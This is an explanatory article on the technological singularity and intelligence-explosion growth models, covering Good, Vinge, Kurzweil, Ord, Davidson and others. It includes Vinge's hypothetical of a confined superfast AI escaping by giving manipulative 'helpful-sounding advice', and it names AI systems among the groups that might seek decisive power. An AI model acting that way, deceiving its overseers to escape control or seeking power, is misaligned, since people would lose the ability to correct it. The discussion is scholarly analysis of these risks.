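# The technological singularity: whether accelerating growth in capability creates new kinds of power

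## What people mean by the singularity, and the argument from growth to power

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technology to change too fast for people to predict or control. In the usual account, researchers build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is better than they are at designing machines, that system designs a better one, and the process repeats. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s. The word has since gained several meanings, not all of them compatible.

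Much of the interest in the singularity comes from what it would mean for power. If capability grows very fast, some people may become able to do things nobody could do before, well ahead of others who want something different. Whether fast growth leads to this depends on the kind of growth and the kind of power in question.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and pioneered electronic computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in any form people know. This account is one sentence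 in a long memoir, paraphrased by Ulam, and does not mention intelligent machines. In complex analysis, which both men knew well, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value and so has no limit, finite or infinite. If they meant the technical sense (Ulam does not say), they were describing a future that nobody can predict by extrapolating from the past, rather than a quantity that grows to infinity.

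The same memoir records a forecast by von Neumann that failed. After the Second World War, he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that von Neumann had relied too much on formal game theory.

The idea of a self-improving machine came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report on early learning machines, Good (1959) wrote that once people have a good enough machine, they can set it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

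His better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965), came six years later and opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity will design better machines than they do. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the year 2000, but nobody did.

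Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, brought the two strands together in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He read von Neumann as speaking of ordinary progress, but thought the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence. Without it, he argued, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He saw four ways superhuman intelligence might come about: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

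Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can imagine "what if" and solve many problems thousands of times faster than that. Minds that run such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals, and beyond it "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge quoted Good's passage, including its closing condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but thought Good had not followed the idea through. He argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If he were wrong, he wrote, hardware would get very powerful and then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and no machine would ever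 become aware.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularize the word, and he changed its meaning. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil attributes this acceleration to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each technological advance helps people design the next. He estimated that the rate at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another doubles every decade. At that rate, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000.

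Kurzweil sees the singularity as a merger of people with their machines. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept his date of about 2045 and stressed that the word is a metaphor for how hard it is to grasp such a radical shift with present human intelligence. He expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt as it happens. Vinge, by contrast, thought the world afterward would be fundamentally strange even if the transition went well.

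### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was annoyed to see these ideas mixed into one. He separated three schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

- Accelerating change. Technology feeds on itself, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions with fair precision.
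- The event horizon. All progress so far has come out of human brains, and a future shaped by better minds will differ in kind from anything before. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move next, one would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue does.
- The intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction: each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process hits physical limits.

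The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. Yudkowsky points out that this person is predicting what the event-horizon school holds to be unpredictable. The forecast also assumes that much smarter designers would not make the doubling faster.

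A person can hold any one of the three views without the other two. An economist might expect technology to keep speeding up because the world trains more researchers and gives them better tools, while thinking that machines will remain tools and that forecasts will stay about as good as they are now. Someone else might think that progress is slowing down, but that a laboratory will produce one superhuman machine after a century of effort, and that this machine could baffle everyone even though it will never manage to improve on itself. A third person might expect AI research to move slowly for decades until machines can do the research, and then to explode, with results that people can partly foresee. Similarly, a chess spectator who has no idea what Deep Blue will play next can still say with some confidence who will win.

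For the question of power, the useful definition of "intelligence explosion" is a moderate one, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI. This loop, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which help build the next, is called recursive self-improvement. Some authors reserve the word "explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, which is a far stronger claim.

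### Three kinds of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays the same. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate rises and the doubling times shrink. Singular growth is an extreme case of super-exponential growth in which the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite length of time, and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date.

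The table below shows the year in which each of three invented quantities reaches a given size. All three start at 1 in year 0 and first double after ten years. The exponential quantity continues to double every ten years. For the super-exponential quantity, each doubling takes ten years divided by the number of that doubling, so the first four take 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 years. For the singular quantity, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

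| Doublings | Size | Exponential | Super-exponential | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 30 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 50 | 22.8 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 29.3 | 19.98 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 200 | 36.0 | ten minutes before year 20 |

The super-exponential and singular quantities complete their third doubling less than a year apart, so they would be hard to distinguish in slightly noisy data. But only the singular quantity grows without limit as year 20 approaches. It equals 20 divided by the number of years left until year 20, which has the same form as 1/x, the function Kurzweil uses to explain what mathematicians mean by a singularity. Past year 20 the formula gives negative numbers, which make no sense for a population or an economy. No real quantity gets that far, so a good fit to such a curve is best read as a sign that the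 pattern must break before that date.

Kurzweil's own curves are among the milder kinds. He describes most technological change as exponential, and growth in information technology as "double" exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The super-exponential column is close to double exponential growth. Kurzweil concedes that growth remains finite throughout and that, mathematically, there is no rupture.

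An exponential curve has no special point where growth takes off, because it looks the same at every scale. On a chart of ten doublings, the line looks flat until about the seventh and then rises steeply. On a chart of twenty, those first ten doublings all look flat, and the bend appears at about the seventeenth. Waiting one doubling time multiplies every value by two, and halving the scale of the vertical axis restores the same picture. The position of the bend therefore depends on where the chart ends. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technological trends were beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", and in 2024 that the world had entered the steep part in the early 2020s, but one could defend any date on an exponential curve.

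Something in the world that the curve runs into can make a point on it special. Kurzweil tells a parable about a lake whose owner goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water. Seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The pads grew at the same rate throughout, and the last days mattered because the lake had limited space.

A discontinuity, meaning a jump well above the earlier trend, therefore requires more than exponential growth. The growth rate has to change, as it would if AI took over AI research. Steady growth can still have a sudden effect when it crosses a threshold, as it did at the lake, but then the consequences are surprising even though the trend continued as expected.

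### More power and new power

A group's absolute power is what it can do, while its relative power is its ability to get its way compared with its rivals. Suppose two families have equal savings and both want the only house for sale on their street. If both double their savings, each can afford twice as many holidays, but neither has a better chance of getting the house. If one doubles its savings and the other triples them, the first is richer than before but will probably be outbid for the house.

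The other distinction is between a group having more power and having qualitatively new power, which is the ability to bring about an outcome that more of the older means could not have achieved in the time available. A baker who buys a second van can deliver twice as many loaves, which is more power. Now suppose a house catches fire five kilometres from the fire station. One runner would need half an hour to raise the alarm, and so would a hundred, but a telephone call takes a minute. The telephone brings qualitatively new power here because the alarm is urgent. If the fire could wait until evening, a runner would be enough, and the telephone would be a convenience.

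Vinge drew a similar line between two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a better mind, though he admitted that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would come.

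Speed alone can be enough when there is a deadline, though. A mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers does about 19,000 years of thinking in one of their weeks. Vinge used the same ratio to argue against confining such a mind, saying that over years of its own time it would surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that would also set it free.

The two distinctions are independent. A new kind of power changes nobody's relative position if everybody gets it at the same time, and an army can overwhelm its neighbour just by having more soldiers. People worry most about one group alone holding a new kind of power, perhaps with a lead large enough to dominate all the others if it chooses. The literature calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

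### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky complained that many definitions of the singularity have no premises and no conclusions. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a futurist movement, defined it as the moment when technology develops at its fastest, and he asked what follows from that. The worry about power does have premises and a conclusion, although different authors supply different parts. Together, these parts form an argument with five steps.

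Someone who gives each of the five steps a four in five chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain a chance of about one in three. But a later step can also come true without the earlier ones. For example, a government could gain a new kind of weapon through ordinary human research, without a self-improving machine. Surveys of experts bear on all five steps, but they are less specific than the other evidence, and the experts are guessing about something that has never happened.

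1. AI improves AI. AI systems take over more and more of the work of building their successors. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop will probably be automatic first and has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train a new model. Chip production will probably come last, because it has to wait for new factories. The evidence here consists of measurements: how much of their own research AI companies hand over to AI systems, and how well those systems do on research tasks.

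2. Progress accelerates. Each improvement has to help the search for the next one by more than that search gets harder. The demanding version of the claim is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up although outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power, stay fixed. Progress that speeds up because companies spend more every year does not meet that standard. Growth models and philosophers' formal versions of Good's argument bear on this step, and so do the long record of population and output and the recent trends in AI.

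3. New kinds of power follow. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* names new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rest on AI and races to grab resources beyond Earth among the possible results. To judge this step one can look at past inventions and ask whether more of the older means would have done the same job in time. Tests of current AI systems on dangerous tasks also count, as do the limits that experiments, factories and physics put on what intelligence can achieve quickly.

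4. Some groups gain faster than others. Vinge argued that every advance in automation carries so large an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures that "someone else will get them first". That explains why rivals keep racing. It does not explain why one of them should pull away, since the others may copy the leader or catch up at lower cost. The relevant evidence is how quickly followers have closed the gap, in AI and in earlier technologies.

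5. Because their goals differ, the situation becomes unstable. The groups may be states, companies or factions within a government. They may also include AI systems, if people fail to give them the aim that Good asked for in 1959. Nobody has to be malicious for trouble to start. A group that is gaining strength cannot bind itself not to use that strength later, and a rival in decline may therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. They study it with formal models of bargaining and war and with historical data on rising and declining powers, including the rivalries that never came to a fight.

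## What theory says about runaway growth

The second of the five steps, the claim that progress accelerates, lends itself best to mathematics. Most models of it come down to one equation for how fast the capability of AI systems rises:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is capability in some unit, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r measures how much a gain in capability helps to find the next one. If A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast. That factor is about 1.4 when r is 0.5, 2 when r is 1, and about 2.3 when r is 1.2.

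### Solving the growth equation

Dividing both sides by A^r and integrating over time gives, for a starting value A₀ and any r other than 1,

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt

When r is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily and A grows as a power of time, which in the long run is slower than any exponential. When r equals 1, A grows exponentially, as A₀e^(kt). When r is above 1, the factor (1−r) is negative, so the right-hand side shrinks and reaches zero at time A₀^(1−r) / ((r−1)k). The left-hand side is then A raised to a negative power, which can be zero only if A is infinite.

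The table shows the three cases when A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 148 | infinite |

With r = 1.2, the first doubling takes about eight months and each later one takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before. The earlier table, in which an invented quantity reached infinity at year 20, shows the case r = 2 with a much smaller k.

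Small differences in r around 1 have little effect at first. After one year, an r of 0.9 gives 2.6 times the starting level and an r of 1.1 gives 2.9 times. After ten years, the lower value gives 1,024 times the starting level, while the higher one has reached infinity. A thousandfold gain in ten years is still very fast, so growth can change a great deal without running away.

### Ideas get harder to find

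Models of AI research usually take their value of r from an equation by the economist Charles Jones. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones wanted to explain why the number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown about fivefold since 1950 while productivity grew no faster than before. In the notation now common in work on AI, his equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

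In Jones's model, A is the stock of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work when they work at the same time. With λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β is positive and allows for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

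With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially because the exponent on A, 1−β, is below 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). Growth is exponential only if this rate stays constant, which requires L^λ to grow as fast as A^β. Technology then grows by λ/β percent for each percent of growth in the number of researchers. In Jones's account, a growing population supplied the extra researchers.

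AI could supply them much faster. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for the amount of research that one unit of computing power yields. With an amount C of computing power, the labour available is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which makes research 2^λ times as productive, but it also makes new ideas 2^β times as hard to find. Growth therefore runs away if λ exceeds β.

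The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that A here measures efficiency, not intelligence. The model describes a growing number of equally able researchers, and he calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent.

Researchers use the letter r for different numbers. Ord's r is the exponent in the growth equation, 1 + λ − β. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses r for λ/β, the number of times that software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Both numbers equal 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether growth runs away, but their values usually differ otherwise, as the table shows for λ = 0.7.

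| β | Ord's r (1 + λ − β) | Davidson's r (λ/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The growth equation reaches infinity in two years with the correct exponent, 1.5, but in under five months if a reader uses Davidson's 3.5 instead.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, someone has to design, train or build the improved system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the generation time, and he argues that whether a singularity is possible depends on it.

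*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, presents a model of runaway growth. Suppose AI systems take over the work that keeps Moore's law going. Every doubling of computer speed then makes these systems think twice as fast, which halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computer speed in the model is infinite.

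The model works because the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half. The twentieth would take two minutes, in which the systems would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

If the generation time stays fixed, no singularity is possible, however large each improvement is. Suppose each generation adds the square of current capability. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite after every generation, and only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum, such as a day. In the continuous version of the rule, dA/dt = A², capability starting from 1 reaches infinity in the time of a single generation.

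Ord turns this into a theorem with two conditions. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth trip and ΔAₙ the capability that it adds. Growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- The lengths of all the trips add up to a finite time, so that infinitely many trips fit into it. In symbols, ΣTₙ < ∞. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes break a journey into infinitely many stages.
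- Capability eventually passes every finite level. In symbols, ΣΔAₙ = ∞. This is the boundlessness condition.

For capability to grow without limit in a finite time, rounds of improvement must shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many are complete after two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not shorten fast enough, because their total length keeps rising without limit. The capability gained in each round can also shrink, since gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on still add up without limit.

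Exceeding one condition cannot make up for falling short on the other, and Ord's examples of this also show that whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In one example, the nth trip takes 1/n years and each trip multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth trip, just over two years in, it has 620 digits, yet this growth is not singular. In another, trips shrink very slightly faster and each adds only 1/n to capability. This growth is singular, but capability takes about a hundred years to become infinite and stays modest until almost the end. The first process is far more worrying as a source of new kinds of power, even though it has no singularity.

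Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is rare in continuous models but normal once the delay is taken into account. Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of a singularity. If capability rose by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, growth would be super-exponential, but capability would never reach infinity. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth is super-exponential or leads to a singularity, because both depend on the whole future course of the process.

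### Growth through software alone

Generation times depend on what the AI systems are improving. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine the quickest route, which is improving software. They ask whether software progress alone would keep speeding up if AI systems could do all the work of AI research and the amount of computer hardware then stayed fixed. They count everything except hardware as software: algorithms, training methods, data and the programs that connect a model to tools.

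One toy model starts with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the system runs twice as efficiently, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers and the number rises by half each time after that, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the total time for all later doublings combined with these approaches eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

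Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown to find out which case resembles reality. The result is Davidson's r. The research group Epoch AI estimated r at about 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson add rough allowances for improvements these figures miss, such as entirely new capabilities, and arrive at about 1 to 4.

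They then cut this to about 0.5 to 2, because all the estimates come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra hardware. The lower range includes values on both sides of the threshold, and they conclude only that an explosion is "at least decently likely". *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

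Software could still improve quickly with r below 1. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, and software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before, and the equation reaches infinity in less than three months. This calculation assumes that every gain takes effect immediately, but training a leading model takes about three months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson argue that training time would therefore delay an explosion but not prevent it. According to Ord, training time can shrink only to some minimum, after which growth can no longer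 be singular.

The model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that this implies enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

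An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI systems spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, on a scale like Davidson's. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the runs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle.

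Hardware need not stay fixed. Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by how many feedback loops they need. A software explosion needs only better software. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI systems to design better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs AI and robots to build more chips as well. Forethought's researchers put the probability that progress would keep accelerating at about 50 percent with software alone, 75 percent with chip technology added, and 90 percent with all three loops, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation or war.

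The higher odds for chip technology and chip production have separate explanations. Historically, the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about five times for each doubling of the effort put into hardware research. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which is a return of 1, and any improvement in the robots pushes the return above 1. But these loops also have longer delays, because new chip technology takes many months and new factories take years. The types of explosion most likely to accelerate are therefore the least likely to be sudden. Suddenness matters for power because a software explosion could happen inside one company, while a full-stack explosion would involve miners, chipmakers and builders in many countries.

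### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. A company with a million automated researchers could still have most of them waiting for computing time. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one research input can replace another. When σ is above 1, one input can substitute for the other, and when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. If the two inputs count equally and computing power stays fixed while the number of AI researchers rises a millionfold, research output rises about 250,000-fold with σ = 2 but less than doubles with σ = 0.5.

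The threshold for runaway growth therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, growth still runs away when λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can run away only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Even a fixed group of human researchers would then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, so thinking and computing power are good substitutes. But leading models also grew, so experiments close to their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate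 of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. The data consist of only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this could badly distort the estimate for large experiments. When they changed how they calculated the price of computing power, the favourable estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

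Eth and Davidson give several reasons why the computing bottleneck might not slow progress much. More efficient software lets the same machines run more experiments. AI systems could also design experiments better, catch bugs beforehand and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. They could concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

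In Whitfill and Wu's setup, more efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but it also lets companies train more powerful leading models, so the number of experiments they can run at the scale of those models stays the same. The first reply therefore works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that don't grow with the leading models. If researchers rely on small experiments, a fixed ability to extrapolate a thousandfold gives only a one-time thousandfold increase in the number of possible experiments. To sustain an explosion, the AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. They might, since judging what a small test implies for a large model is itself a research skill, but nobody has measured whether that skill improves fast enough.

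Experiments are only one possible constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also lists human labour, computing power for running AI systems and computing power for training them.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's reply

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's passage into a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argues that people will build human-level AI, that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that this in turn will lead to superintelligence, which would be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents the systems from using their abilities, such as a disaster or a decision not to continue.

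The last step rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designers could then design one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. He supports this by noting that modest differences among people can lead to huge differences in what they design, as between Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer, and the average person, whose designs have no comparable result.

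If intelligence grew by 10 percent each generation, it would reach a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. That would take about twelve years if a generation lasted three months, and about half a century if it lasted a year. This growth is exponential in the number of generations, and the growth rate does not have to increase. Chalmers's conclusion therefore requires a long run of gains that do not shrink, which is a weaker condition than the second step of the argument about power requires.

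But the gains must not shrink too quickly. If generations gain 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level. If each generation's gain is instead 10 percent divided by its number in the sequence (10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent), intelligence grows without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double. Chalmers himself listed diminishing returns among the possible obstacles. The Turing example does little to rule out diminishing returns, because it concerns one difference between people, and the thesis has to hold at every level above human intelligence.

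The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have given too little support for the growth they assume. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow down.

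One reason growth might not run away is that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This shows diminishing returns, but whether growth passes the threshold depends on how strong they are. Research effort doubled a little over four times, while chip density doubled about twenty times. Davidson's r, the number of doublings in chip density per doubling of effort, is therefore near 5, far above the threshold of 1. This overstates the researchers' contribution, because they also had increasingly expensive factories to work with. Even so, the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find does not put progress below the threshold.

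Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Ord shows that this depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in rating and exponentially in odds, and nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence. This is as much a problem for Chalmers as for Thorstad, because without an agreed scale, a proportionate increase in intelligence, such as 10 percent, has no definite meaning. The choice of scale matters less to whether growth is singular, because if a quantity passes every limit by some date, so does its logarithm.

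Thorstad's other objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If a tenth of a research process cannot go any faster, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, however much the rest speeds up. How far this applies to AI depends on the dispute about experiments and on how many tasks still need people. Physical limits will certainly stop growth eventually, but their importance depends on how far away they are. Forethought estimates that software could improve by a factor of about ten trillion before reaching them. If past trends held, that would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This estimate is a rough extrapolation far outside anyone's experience.

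Thorstad is right that Chalmers assumed proportionality without establishing it. Thorstad's evidence shows that returns diminish, which Jones's equation already allows for, but not that they diminish fast enough to stop acceleration. Published estimates for software fall on both sides of 1.

### What an infinity in a model means

Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models expects capability to become infinite. A model can still be useful if it fits well over a short time and a very large range of capability before it breaks down.

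Sometimes an infinity comes only from the choice of measure. If a system's error rate falls to zero on a certain day, the average time it works before making a mistake becomes infinite that day, but its share of correct answers only reaches 100 percent. The system may be no better at anything else.

If the quantity cannot become infinite, some condition behind its runaway growth must stop holding before that point. Ord expects that the generation time will stop shrinking first. On the path he finds plausible, growth begins at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI systems shorten the research loop, settles into a much faster exponential once the loop cannot get any shorter, and levels off as the quantity nears some ceiling.

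If each new generation of chips must take at least three months, the doublings in Solomonoff's example take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, and then 3 months each. At the end of year 4, when the original model gives infinite speed, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then grows sixteenfold a year until they meet some other limit.

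## What the long record of population and output shows

In 1960, three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to the world's population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 population estimates that ran from about the time of Christ to 1958. In the journal *Science* they gave the formula

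N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves, which makes this a case of singular growth. The exact day is simply 2026.87 turned into a calendar date, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The three expected such a curve because people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the hazards of nature. Most other animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food. The three joked that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve, since they expected food technology to keep up with population.

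In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer lists later estimates of world population up to 1990. The table compares the formula with these estimates, a 2024 figure from the United Nations (2024), and a UN projection for mid-2026 in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
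| 1800 | 830 million | 900 million |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2024 | 76 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

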